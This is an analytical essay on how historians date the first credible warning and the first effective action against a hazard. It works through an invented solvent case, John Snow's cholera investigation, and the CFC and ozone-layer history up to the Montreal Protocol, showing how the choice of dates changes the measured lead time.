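# When a warning becomes credible and an action effective: how the choice of dates sets measured lead times

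## What a lead time measures and where its two dates come from

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including radiation, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency wanted to learn how governments and others had responded to early warnings, and whether they could have prevented more of the harm. The answer depends largely on the lead time, which is the number of years between the first credible warning of a technological hazard and the first effective action against it. Whoever measures a lead time has to choose both dates, and two careful people can choose so differently that one finds a quick response and the other finds a failure lasting decades.

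### How the agency asked for its dates

The editors asked every author four questions: when the first credible scientific "early warning" of potential harm came; what the main actions or inactions of regulators and others were, and when they occurred; what costs and benefits resulted, and who bore them; and what lessons the case offered for later decisions. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that draws the histories together, describes the key point of the first two questions as the length of the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it, and finds that gap long in many of the cases. But the authors had been asked for main actions, which need not be effective (a law that nobody enforces is still a main event in the history of a hazard), so a reader who wants to measure the gap has to go back to each chapter and decide which action counts as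 effective.

The editors let the authors decide what "credible" meant, and most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Michael Gilbertson had spent most of his career researching the pollution of the Great Lakes and pressing for a clean-up. The European Environment Agency disclosed these backgrounds and explained that it had wanted people who already knew the cases in depth. Such authors know where the early documents are. Many have also spent years arguing that someone should have acted sooner, which may lead them to find an old warning more credible than its first readers did. No one knows whether this bias exists or how large it is. Testing for it would require other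 authors, with no stake in the cases, to date the same histories.

The editors wanted conclusions to rest on "the spirit of the times" and avoid hindsight. This rule is sound but hard to follow, because historians look for early warnings about asbestos only after learning that it kills people. Every hazard in the collection had proved real (the editors looked for false alarms and found none they could use), so almost any old text that mentions harm starts to look like a warning. Some of these texts are precursors, which look like warnings only to people who know what came later. A credible warning is one that a competent reader had good reason to take seriously, given what was known at the time.

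The wording of the first question has also changed. David Gee, one of the 2001 editors, asked for the first "plausible" early warning in the slides for a talk to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE), an American network (CHE's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, 2013). *Late Lessons From Early Warnings about Hazards*, the summary of a lecture he gave at the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy (CCCEP), a British research centre, describes the interval as running from the first plausible scientific evidence of harm to the first effective initiatives for reducing it. Plausible is a weaker standard than credible, since an idea can be plausible with very little evidence behind it. It therefore tends to give an earlier warning date, and so a longer lead time, for the same history. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*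 (2013), the editors used seven structuring questions and had experts review the case studies, though they again chose authors who were substantially involved in their subjects.

Even the preface to the first volume uses different kinds of dates. The European Environment Agency started the count for radiation in 1896, with the first reports of injuries, and the count for asbestos in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described harm from the dust. For CFCs it chose 1974, the year of a theory about future damage, and conceded that some people might point to important earlier clues. Reports of injuries and a theory about future damage can both be credible warnings, but a theory may leave regulators time to prevent the damage altogether, which is no longer possible once people have been injured.

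### Four starts and four ends

Forecasters use the term "lead time" differently. The glossary of the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a United Nations centre, defines it as the time from a forecast's publication to the period it covers, so a rainfall forecast for June published in April has a lead time of two months. A long lead time is good in forecasting because people have longer to prepare, but in the study of hazards the interval ends with the action, and a long one is usually bad. From here on, a lead time is the number of years from a chosen warning date to a chosen action date, always stated with both dates.

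A lead time runs from the warning date to the action date, each of which is the date of a chosen event. Historians and campaigners mostly choose from four kinds of warning event and four kinds of action event.

| Kind of date | Event that fixes it |
|---|---|
| **Warning dates** | |
| First hypothesis | The first published statement that the technology could cause the harm in question, and how |
| Observed harm | The first published evidence that the predicted damage is occurring |
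| Scientific consensus | The point at which most relevant experts, or an official assessment, accept the hazard |
| Public salience | The point at which the hazard draws sustained attention from the press, voters and legislators |
| **Action dates** | |
| Formal act | The adoption of a treaty, law or pledge, whatever its effect |
| Entry into force | The day from which the act binds those it covers |
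| Measured reduction | A recorded fall in emissions, exposure or another quantity that tracks the hazard |
| Sufficient action | Commitments strong enough, if kept, to bring the hazard down to a stated safe level |

These events need not happen in the order of the table. Injuries can appear before anyone has a hypothesis about them, and newspapers can report a hazard long before officials accept it in an assessment. Sufficient action is the least stable of the eight, because later research may show that limits that looked sufficient when legislators set them are too high. The European Environment Agency observed in the conclusions to its second volume that asbestos, lead and several other agents had proved harmful at lower and lower exposures, often with no identifiable safe threshold. The agency also found that most of the hazards it studied caused more kinds of harm than people had expected.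 Each kind may have its own first hypothesis, so anyone measuring a lead time has to specify the harm as well as the technology.

With the two dates chosen, the rest is subtraction:

*lead time = action date − warning date*, or *L = A − W*.

Four possible start dates and four possible end dates give up to sixteen lead times for a single history, as the invented case of a solvent shows. In 1960 a chemist publishes an argument that the solvent will seep into wells and damage people's kidneys. In 1970 doctors report kidney damage near a plant that uses it, and by 1974 the press and legislators are giving the problem steady attention. Parliament passes a law in 1976, and the law comes into force in 1979. An official assessment accepts the hazard in 1982. Concentrations in the wells start to fall in 1985, and in 1995 a second law sets limits strict enough to bring the concentrations down to the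 stated safe level.

| Warning date | Formal act, 1976 | Entry into force, 1979 | Measured reduction, 1985 | Sufficient action, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis, 1960 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 35 |
| Observed harm, 1970 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 25 |
| Public salience, 1974 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| Scientific consensus, 1982 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 13 |

A minister could truthfully claim that parliament acted within two years of public concern, while a kidney patient could use the same undisputed chronology to complain, just as truthfully, of a 35-year delay. The two negative values mean that parliament acted before the event chosen as the warning, which here is to its credit. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious threats before there is strong proof of harm, which in effect means aiming for negative lead times when the count starts at scientific consensus.

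The difference between the largest and smallest lead times equals the span of the warning dates plus the span of the action dates. Here that is 22 years (1960 to 1982) plus 19 years (1976 to 1995), or 41 years. The same sum holds for any history, so where scientists take a long time to agree, the range of possible lead times will be wide however fast legislators act.

If *H* is the date of observed harm, then *A − W = (H − W) + (A − H)*, where *H − W* is the forecaster's interval. For the solvent, ten of the 16 years from first hypothesis to formal act passed before doctors reported damage, and six passed after. Had the damage taken twenty years to appear, acting after 16 years would have been soon enough to prevent at least some of it. We therefore can't judge from a lead time alone whether an action came too late. We also need to know when the harm arrived or became irreversible.

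Subtracting calendar years can misstate a lead time by almost a year in either direction, which matters for a lead time of two years but hardly at all for one of thirty. If the chosen action has not yet happened, the time since the warning is only a minimum lead time, and it grows by a year every year. The subtraction also gives a lead time when the action was not a response to the warning, for example when emissions fell because a factory went bankrupt.

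### What can make a warning credible

At least four things can lead a reader to take a warning seriously: the competence of its source, a stated mechanism, evidence, and acceptance by other experts. Competence is the easiest to date, since a physician or a factory inspector already has it on the day of publication, but it is a weak test because competent people publish many worries that come to nothing. A mechanism, meaning a step-by-step account of how the technology would cause the harm, makes a warning easier to check and harder to dismiss as vague unease. Acceptance by other experts is the most demanding of the four and often comes last. Requiring it moves the warning date to the date of scientific consensus, which rules out early warnings by definition.

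Evidence is the hardest to date, because it accumulates and somebody has to decide how much is enough. In its 2001 conclusions, the European Environment Agency distinguished ignorance, in which nobody knows of the impact, from uncertainty, in which people know the impact but not its probability, and from risk, in which they know both. It classed antibiotic resistance caused by the use of antibiotics in animal feed as uncertainty from 1969 on. A warning that identifies a previously unknown impact can be credible years before anyone can state its probability. The agency also described levels of proof that run from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt", and called the choice between them a political decision. Gee's slides for CHE list more levels, and place the 2001 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body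 that assesses climate science, at "balance of probabilities" and its 2007 assessment at "reasonable certainty". The choice between those two levels alone moves the warning date for the same hazard by six years.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what the warning asks people to do. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician, set out nine viewpoints in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal; as *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains, he did not intend them as hard and fast rules. Gee's slides also contain Hill's views on when to act. He would have accepted "relatively slight evidence" for banning a pill for pregnant women and "fair evidence" for reducing exposure to a probably carcinogenic oil at work, but wanted "very strong evidence" before the state restricted smoking or fatty diets. On this view the same data can be a sufficient warning for a cheap measure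 and an insufficient one for an expensive measure. I

t follows that a date for the first credible warning is incomplete until its author has said what action the warning was supposed to justify.

### John Snow and the Broad Street pump

The London physician John Snow's warning about cholera is a good test because it met these conditions in different years. In 1849 he published, at his own expense, a 30-page pamphlet on how the disease spreads. According to the reconstruction of his reasoning in Brody and Rip (2000), Snow held that cholera was a disease of the gut and that all its symptoms came from loss of fluid. He inferred that the agent must enter by mouth, multiply in the gut and pass to other people through faeces, and that over longer distances it must travel in drinking water contaminated with sewage. His warning had a competent source in Snow himself, a mechanism, and evidence from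 two local outbreaks in south London.

Much better evidence came in 1854. Two companies supplied water along the same streets in south London, and one, Lambeth, had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. Snow went door to door to find out which company had supplied the homes of people who had died of cholera. The death rate was 14 times higher among customers of the other company, Southwark and Vauxhall, according to *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*.

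He broke off this work in early September to investigate an outbreak around Golden Square, where about 500 people died in ten days. From a list of 83 deaths, he established that 61 of the dead had drunk from the pump in Broad Street. Only ten had lived clearly nearer to another pump, and of those, five came from families who always sent to Broad Street for water and three were children who went to school near there. On 7 September he presented his findings to the parish Board of Guardians, and the pump's handle was removed the next day. The guardians doubted that the pump was the source and agreed to the removal as an experiment, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity.

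Medical authorities did not accept Snow's theory. The Royal College of Physicians called it "untenable". A scientific committee of the General Board of Health, the national authority, saw "no reason to adopt this belief" about the pump. The European Environment Agency dates the board's verdict to 1854, but *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) lists the committee's report among the publications of 1855. A parish committee that included Snow supported him on the pump in 1855 but did not endorse his whole account of the disease. In 1856 the board's medical officer, John Simon, reported much the same link between cholera and south London's water, without mentioning Snow.

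The German bacteriologist Robert Koch announced his discovery of the cholera organism in 1884. Even that date has a rival, since the Italian microscopist Filippo Pacini had described the organism in 1854 and named it as the cause; bacteriologists now officially credit him with the discovery, as Paneth and colleagues point out. With the removal of the handle in 1854 as the action date, the possible starts give these lead times:

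| Event taken as the warning | Warning date | Lead time to 1854 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow publishes his theory and its mechanism | 1849 | 5 |
| Snow presents the evidence on the pump | 1854 | 0 (one day) |
| The parish committee accepts the pump as the source | 1855 | −1 |
| Koch announces the organism | 1884 | −30 |

Snow's 1849 pamphlet counts as a credible warning in the sense defined above because a competent reader that year had good reason to investigate his idea, not because he turned out to be right. By September 1854 such a reader also had good reason to take off a pump handle, since a mistake would only have annoyed some residents. Preferring Snow's whole theory to its rival required stronger reasons, and the experts of 1855 were not yet persuaded. Brody and Rip quote one of his critics, Edmund Parkes, a respected authority on cholera. Parkes studied Snow's map and saw deaths thinning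 out in a rough circle around Broad Street, as one would expect from something in the air. If the water was to blame, he asked, why had cholera not struck equally wherever people drank it? He added that the district had so many pumps that any outbreak would have had one close by.

The action date also has problems. Deaths around Golden Square peaked between 31 August and 2 September, so the outbreak was already declining when the pump handle was removed. The removal also cut exposure at only one pump. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* treats the pump's closing as the response to the comparison of the two water companies, but Snow had persuaded the guardians with his separate inquiry into the Broad Street deaths. The Lambeth company's move to cleaner water, complete by 1853, reduced exposure for many more people. The lead time from the 1849 pamphlet to this move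 is four years, although Brody and Rip describe the move as something Snow learned of afterwards and then used for his research.

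## CFCs and the ozone layer: a lead time of two, thirteen or twenty-one years

The 1974 warning about CFCs concerned damage that nobody had yet seen, whereas people were already dying of cholera when John Snow published his theory of the disease. Governments signed a treaty to restrict CFCs in 1987, 13 years after the warning but only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. They took until 1995, 21 years after the warning, to agree on limits strict enough to return the atmosphere's chlorine to its late-1970s level.

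### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. According to Joe Farman's chapter for the European Environment Agency, Thomas Midgley of General Motors recommended two of them, CFC-11 and CFC-12, as refrigerants in 1929 because they were efficient, non-toxic and non-flammable, and the chemical company Du Pont began making CFC-12 in 1930. Companies later used CFCs as propellants in spray cans and to blow plastic foam. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew from 544 tonnes in 1934 to 812,522 tonnes in 1974 (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*).

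CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. They therefore last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, which starts about 11 kilometres up and holds most of the atmosphere's ozone. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. At those heights the ultraviolet light also breaks chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and each free chlorine atom (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

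*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine destroys a great deal of ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

The gases also leave the air very slowly. If releases stop, the concentration after *t* years is

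*C(t) = C(0) × e^(−t/τ)*,

where *τ* is the lifetime of the gas. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 37% of it would remain a century after the last release. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that also destroys ozone, has a lifetime of about five years, and only 2% would remain after twenty. For CFCs, then, a fall in production and a fall in the hazard can be decades apart.

### Which publication was the first warning

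Farman's chronology begins with two laboratory studies, by Weigert in 1907 and by Norrish and Neville in 1934, of how ozone decomposes under light when chlorine is present. Counting from Weigert's paper gives a lead time of 80 years to the 1987 treaty. But Du Pont began producing CFCs 23 years after that paper, so Weigert could hardly have been warning about them. Farman found both papers cited in a 1977 review of stratospheric chemistry, but nothing to suggest that they influenced researchers in the 1960s or early 1970s, so they are precursors rather than warnings.

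To avoid hindsight, Farman imagines a conventional risk assessment of CFCs in 1965. The assessors would have noted that the compounds were inert, non-flammable and barely toxic, and that companies had released them for more than 30 years without apparent harm. Someone who remembered the old experiments could have raised ozone. Farman thinks the others would have replied that ozone molecules outnumber CFC molecules by at least 10,000 to one at the relevant heights. That argument is wrong because the chlorine is regenerated after each reaction and can destroy more ozone, but a competent reader in 1965 would probably have accepted it.

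In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues published a worldwide survey of CFCs, made with a new device that could detect tiny traces. They found that the gases had spread everywhere and that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Because the survey did not identify a harm, it does not count as the first hypothesis. Starting from 1973 instead would add only one year to each lead time.

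Even earlier, in 1972, Du Pont invited other manufacturers to discuss the ecology of these gases, whose releases were approaching a billion pounds a year, and called it prudent to investigate their effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a research fund (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The invitation is evidence that the industry was curious in 1972, but Du Pont had no particular harm in mind and no explanation of how CFCs might cause one.

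In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where light would release chlorine that would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. This is the first hypothesis in the sense used here, and also the best candidate for the first credible warning, because other chemists could check every step. Other researchers cited the paper 67 times in 1975 alone, although few scientists supported it in public, according to Andersen and colleagues.

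The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the federal government within months, in mid-November 1974. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), a Du Pont spokesman called the evidence speculative and warned of massive disruption to an $8 billion industry with some 200,000 workers. In June 1975 Du Pont took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, promising to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. Farman writes that the company denied until 1986 that such evidence existed. The promise in effect let Du Pont choose a second warning date, much later than the first.

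### When the damage appeared and when experts agreed

The usual date of observed harm is May 1985, when Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature*, but other dates are possible. In 1981, Japanese, British and other stations recorded an ozone loss of about 20% over Antarctica, but none of their scientists published the readings that year or checked them against another station's. Shigeru Chubachi published a first report of the seasonal loss in 1984. Andersen and colleagues say the Japanese scientists failed to appreciate what they had found, and Farman says those scientists presented anomalous profiles without identifying a trend. NASA scientists also had satellite readings of very low ozone, which their software had marked as suspect.

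The hole differed somewhat from the damage anyone had predicted. Scientists had expected the first losses 30 to 50 kilometres above the tropics, and only very slow changes in the lower stratosphere near the poles. The May 1985 paper also did not prove that CFCs were responsible. American expeditions to Antarctica gathered that evidence in 1986 and 1987. Requiring proof of the cause as well as the loss would therefore make the date of observed harm a year or two later, just before the treaty.

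Scientific consensus is even harder to date. Farman writes that scientists had reached a consensus on the main issues by the time the treaty came into force, at the start of 1989. But NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that the US National Academy of Sciences verified Molina and Rowland's hypothesis in September 1976, while advising the government to postpone regulation. In 1975 the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, had issued its first global statement on the risks of ozone depletion, according to its ozone bulletin (WMO 2025).

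In November 1979 the academy estimated that 16.5% of the ozone would eventually be lost, but by the early 1980s computer models predicted only small long-term losses, and measurements showed no significant trend. Someone who looked at the evidence in 1983 might reasonably have been less worried than in 1979. So 1976 will do as the date when an official body accepted the mechanism, and about 1989 as the date when most experts accepted that CFCs were causing severe damage. Choosing the second date instead of the first changes the lead time to the 1987 treaty from 11 years to minus two.

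### The American aerosol rules: 1977 or 1978?

The United States set the first binding limits on CFCs. Farman dates the ban on CFCs in spray cans to 1977, while the Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal, dates it to 17 March 1978. The dates differ because American agencies propose a rule, collect comments, adopt a final version and set a later day on which it takes effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) shared the work.

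| Step | Date | Time since June 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA and EPA first propose a phase-out | October 1976 | 2 years 4 months |
| FDA orders warning labels on sprays | April 1977 | 2 years 10 months |
| The agencies propose a detailed timetable | May 1977 | 2 years 11 months |
| The agencies adopt the ban | March 1978 | 3 years 9 months |
| Companies must stop making CFCs for sprays | October 1978 | 4 years 4 months |
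| Companies must stop shipping CFC sprays between states | April 1979 | 4 years 10 months |

The ban was still a proposal open for comment when CPSC announced it in May 1977. By then the FDA had ordered sprays containing food, drugs or cosmetics to carry labels from October warning of the risk to ozone. Farman's date of 1977 therefore fits the proposal and the labels, but the ban did not become formal until March 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) gives the dates on which each part of the ban took effect. Farman adds that Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action. Sweden's ban was not due to start until June 1979, five years after the warning.

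Spray cans were an easy place to start. According to an EPA estimate in the CPSC announcement, the aerosol industry might lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, but consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs usually cost less. The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers, and put off rules for refrigerators and air conditioners, where substitutes were harder to find. The evidence available in 1977 could justify giving up CFC hairspray without settling whether to restrict CFCs in refrigerators.

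These rules are also the most convincing example of precaution in the history of CFCs. The Clean Air Act of 1977 let the government act on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, without conclusive proof. According to Farman, the American ban and the measures other governments took around that time were the first and last unequivocal use of the precautionary principle against ozone loss.

### From Vienna to the first sufficient limits

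International talks moved more slowly. In 1980 the European Community decided to freeze its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut their use in sprays by at least 30% from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. Farman calls the freeze little more than a token gesture, because most factories were running well below capacity. In 1981 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened negotiations for a global convention. The United States wanted controls on particular uses, and the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity.

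They could not settle this, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits. Governments promised to cooperate in research and monitoring, to exchange information on production, and to adopt controls if these proved justified. According to Andersen and colleagues, the text mentions CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might modify the ozone layer. The convention is a formal act by any definition, but a manufacturer could comply fully and still produce as much CFC as before.

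Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. Under its original terms, they had to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze production of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, in 1992. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) sets out these terms. Farman's chronology describes the 1987 protocol as a phase-out, which it became only through later revisions.

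To judge when the commitments became sufficient, one needs a safe level and a measure of the hazard. Farman uses the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the lower atmosphere. Halons contain bromine, and a bromine atom destroys about 58 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, so he counts

*equivalent chlorine = chlorine + 58 × bromine*.

By convention, scientists treat 2.5 parts per billion of equivalent chlorine as significant for the ozone layer. The atmosphere first reached that level in the late 1970s. Neither the 1987 protocol nor the stricter amendments of London (1990) and Copenhagen (1992) guaranteed that chlorine would ever return to it. The adjustments that governments agreed in Vienna in 1995 were the first with a projected return. Amendments in 1997 brought the projected date forward a few years, to between 2050 and 2060. In his chronology, Farman credits the 1997 amendments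 with restoring chlorine levels, but he states explicitly in his text that the 1995 adjustments came first.

Negotiators seem to have accepted weak limits in exchange for unanimity. The protocol allows a two-thirds majority to decide if all efforts at consensus fail, but by 2001 the parties had never put an issue to a vote. Farman suspects that they repeatedly expected agreement to be easier at the next meeting. The limits did become sufficient, but it took eight years from the first signature.

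### Thirty lead times for one hazard

With March 1978 as the date of the American ban and 1989 as the date of consensus, subtraction of calendar years gives:

| Warning date | US aerosol ban adopted, 1978 | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol signed, 1987 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | Sufficient limits, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigert's experiments, 1907 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 88 |
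| Norrish and Neville's experiments, 1934 | 44 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 61 |
| Lovelock's survey, 1973 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | 4 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 21 |
| Ozone hole paper, 1985 | −7 | 0 (−2 months) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Consensus, about 1989 | −11 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

The lead times in the heading come from three of these cells. The ozone hole paper appeared 2 years before the signing of the Montreal Protocol (1987 − 1985). Molina and Rowland's paper appeared 13 years before the signing (1987 − 1974) and 21 years before sufficient limits (1995 − 1974). Counting in months lengthens the shortest lead time to two years and four months (May 1985 to September 1987).

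The lead times run from −11 to 88 years, a range of 99 years. Without the two precursors, which no one in 1974 treated as warnings, the range shrinks to 33 years (−11 to 22). Much of the remaining range depends on whether the warning is dated to the prediction of damage or to its discovery. The 13 years from warning to treaty consist of 11 years in which CFCs were a predicted danger, from 1974 to 1985, and two in which the world knew of the ozone hole.

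Counted from observed harm, the Vienna Convention has a lead time of minus two months, because governments adopted it in March 1985 and the ozone hole paper appeared in May. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the convention restricted nothing and the sign depends on whose discovery counts. If Chubachi's report of 1984 was the first published evidence of harm, the lead time is positive, at between three and fourteen months. The American ban, at minus seven years, is better evidence of foresight because it required companies to stop doing something.

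### Releases fell, rose and fell again

The matrix has no column for measured reduction because the result depends on what one measures. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked in the mid-1970s, before any national ban was in force. According to Auffhammer and colleagues, it fell by an average of 3.54% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by an average of 6.15% a year from 1983 to 1987. Compounded, those averages imply that production fell by about a quarter and then returned to roughly its 1974 level by 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Counting from Molina and Rowland's paper to the first recorded fall would give a lead time of about a year.

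Accounts differ on whether the first fall was a response to the warning. Farman attributes it largely to a downturn in world trade after the oil crisis, and adds that growing use in foam soon offset the cuts in sprays. Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the later phase-out, emphasise the role of consumers and companies. On their account, campaigners called for boycotts, the manufacturer SC Johnson and some competitors began to advertise CFC-free sprays, and almost every American company had switched before the federal ban.

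American figures give that second account some support. EPA reported that releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before the ban took effect. But 300 million pounds is too much if almost every company had already stopped using CFCs in sprays, so either many firms switched in 1978 or that claim is exaggerated. The Federal Register credits the ban with reducing the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95% and eliminating nearly half of the country's total consumption, but part of that reduction must have come from the earlier voluntary switch.

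Farman describes worldwide releases and Andersen and colleagues describe American sprays, so both may be right. The causes are hard to separate statistically. In the model that Auffhammer and colleagues fitted to production from 1958 to 1987, higher oil prices went with lower American production of CFCs, which is consistent with an effect of the oil crisis. National income had no clear effect on American production, although a general downturn should have acted through it. With only 30 years of data, neither result is very secure. If the downturn caused most of the fall, no action produced the reduction measured in the mid-1970s.

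The rise before 1987 may have been partly a response to the coming treaty. International agreements often require cuts from a baseline year (Montreal used 1986), so a country that expects an agreement can gain by producing more beforehand. Auffhammer and colleagues tested for this by modelling the United States and the rest of the world as two players who adjust to each other's output. For every extra tonne that Americans made, producers elsewhere added an estimated 1.06 tonnes before 1975 and 1.78 tonnes between 1983 and 1987. The American response to extra production elsewhere fell from 0.84 tonnes to 0.58 over the same years. The researchers estimate that strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tonnes before the treaty, roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever produced.

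That estimate is fragile because it relies on few observations and treats producers in many countries as if they planned jointly. European firms may just have taken over markets that American firms had left. Still, the incentive was real, and it can make the years just before a formal act look worse than they would have been without the act.

Releases rose again after the signing, and Farman writes that they increased rapidly before the parties' next full meeting. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If the action date is this peak, when a lasting reduction began, the lead time from 1974 is 26 years.

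### Did countries cut before the treaty made them?

If governments were already reducing CFCs for their own reasons, the treaty may have recorded a change rather than caused one, and its signing would be a poor choice of action date. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argued for something close to this. (They examined a treaty on sulphur emissions in a similar way.)

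The ozone layer is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped protect it. A country that acts only in its own interest will take other countries' behaviour as given and cut emissions until the next cut would cost it more than it gains. Richer countries should then cut more, because they are willing to pay more for protection. Murdoch and Sandler found an almost linear relationship between national income and the reductions that countries made in the late 1980s, and concluded that voluntary action could explain the treaty's initial targets. Their related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, called the cuts "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior".

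Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected to the data. The compilers had imputed many of the emission figures, estimating them from other information because countries had not reported them. These estimates overstated the reductions compared with the figures that countries later reported to UNEP. The method of imputation also appeared to create a false correlation between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, he had to reject the linear relationship.

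Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments at the time could respond only to the information they had, which was the disputed data set compiled by the World Resources Institute. Murdoch and Sandler also suspected that the UNEP figures included stockpiles. Large producers probably built up stocks of CFCs before converting their factories to substitutes, which would hide part of their real cuts.

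The first answer may defend their model of how governments reasoned, but it doesn't show that emissions fell, which would require figures for what countries emitted. The second answer is relevant to emissions, because stockpiling would make the UNEP figures too high just when factories were changing over. Neither side's figures are good enough to date the start of a voluntary reduction with confidence.

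Part of the trouble is that "before the treaty" can refer to periods that end at different times. Wagner writes of the run-up to the protocol; Murdoch and Sandler, in their reply, refer to cutbacks before its ratification; and Auffhammer and colleagues describe the 1997 study as covering reductions before the required cuts took effect. A company that switched in 1988 acted after governments had signed the protocol but before it became binding, and may well have switched because it expected the rules. Since world production was still growing in 1987, any voluntary cuts before the signing must have been smaller than the increases elsewhere.

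### Precaution or reaction

The case's reputation for speed rests partly on careless reading. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) models what would have happened if the world had begun to replace CFCs in 1975. Its subtitle, which calls the paper a case study of an "immediate global response" to Molina and Rowland, refers to this hypothetical response. Willi and colleagues report that the public and policymakers actually showed little immediate reaction to the warning, and they describe more than ten years of minimal action. Farman agrees with them on this.

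Auffhammer and colleagues write that American controls "followed quickly" after the first hint of danger in 1974. They are counting to the aerosol ban, which came four years later. Farman complains that serious negotiation waited for severe damage, but he is referring to the global treaty, so both statements can be true.

Whether the Montreal Protocol was precautionary is more contested. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, claimed it as an application of the precautionary principle, and Willi and colleagues report that it is widely credited as the first. Farman thinks that events had overtaken the negotiators. Much of this disagreement comes from which date each man measures from, since each can accept all of the other's dates. Governments signed the Protocol two years before Farman's own date for scientific consensus, which gives a lead time of −2 and supports Benedick, but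 two years after the ozone hole paper, which gives +2 and supports Farman.

Dates can't show whether the ozone hole made governments act. Farman points out that Du Pont accepted the need for some controls only in September 1986, and that the expeditions' press releases were due just as the talks in Montreal ended. He reads the announcement of the treaty as an attempt to preserve the negotiators' credibility before the news arrived. But his own chapter also reports that the Vienna conference authorised UNEP in March 1985 to negotiate a protocol for signature in 1987 if possible. That was two months before the ozone hole paper was published, so the timetable can't have been a reaction to it.

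It is unclear whether governments would have kept to the timetable without the hole. Industry on both sides of the Atlantic resisted regulation until late 1986, when a coalition of about 500 American producers and users began to support international controls. The hole very probably played some part in that change. The most plausible reading is that precaution partly explains the treaty's date, while its content owes more to the hole.

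### What a faster response would have changed

Willi and colleagues estimated how much difference a lead time of one year would have made. In their model, companies replace 97% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in sprays from 1975, and reduce leaks and find substitutes in other uses. They calculated how much chlorine and bromine would then have reached the stratosphere.

In the middle latitudes, the peak would have been about 20% lower and the return to the 1980 level about 20 years sooner. Over the poles, the peak would have been about 30% lower and the hole would have disappeared about 25 years earlier. But the hole would still have formed, however fast governments responded to the 1974 warning, because CFCs produced before then were already in the air or inside equipment.

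The researchers call their assumptions conservative, and some are, such as leaving halons and several other harmful gases at their historical levels. Other assumptions are generous. The researchers assume that engineers could have developed recycling equipment by 1976, but American companies and regulators announced such equipment for car air conditioners in January 1989, under pressure from the protocol. The researchers also assume that developing countries switch at the same time as rich ones. The calculation probably gives a fair idea of the harm done by delay, but a less reliable idea of what governments could have achieved in 1975.

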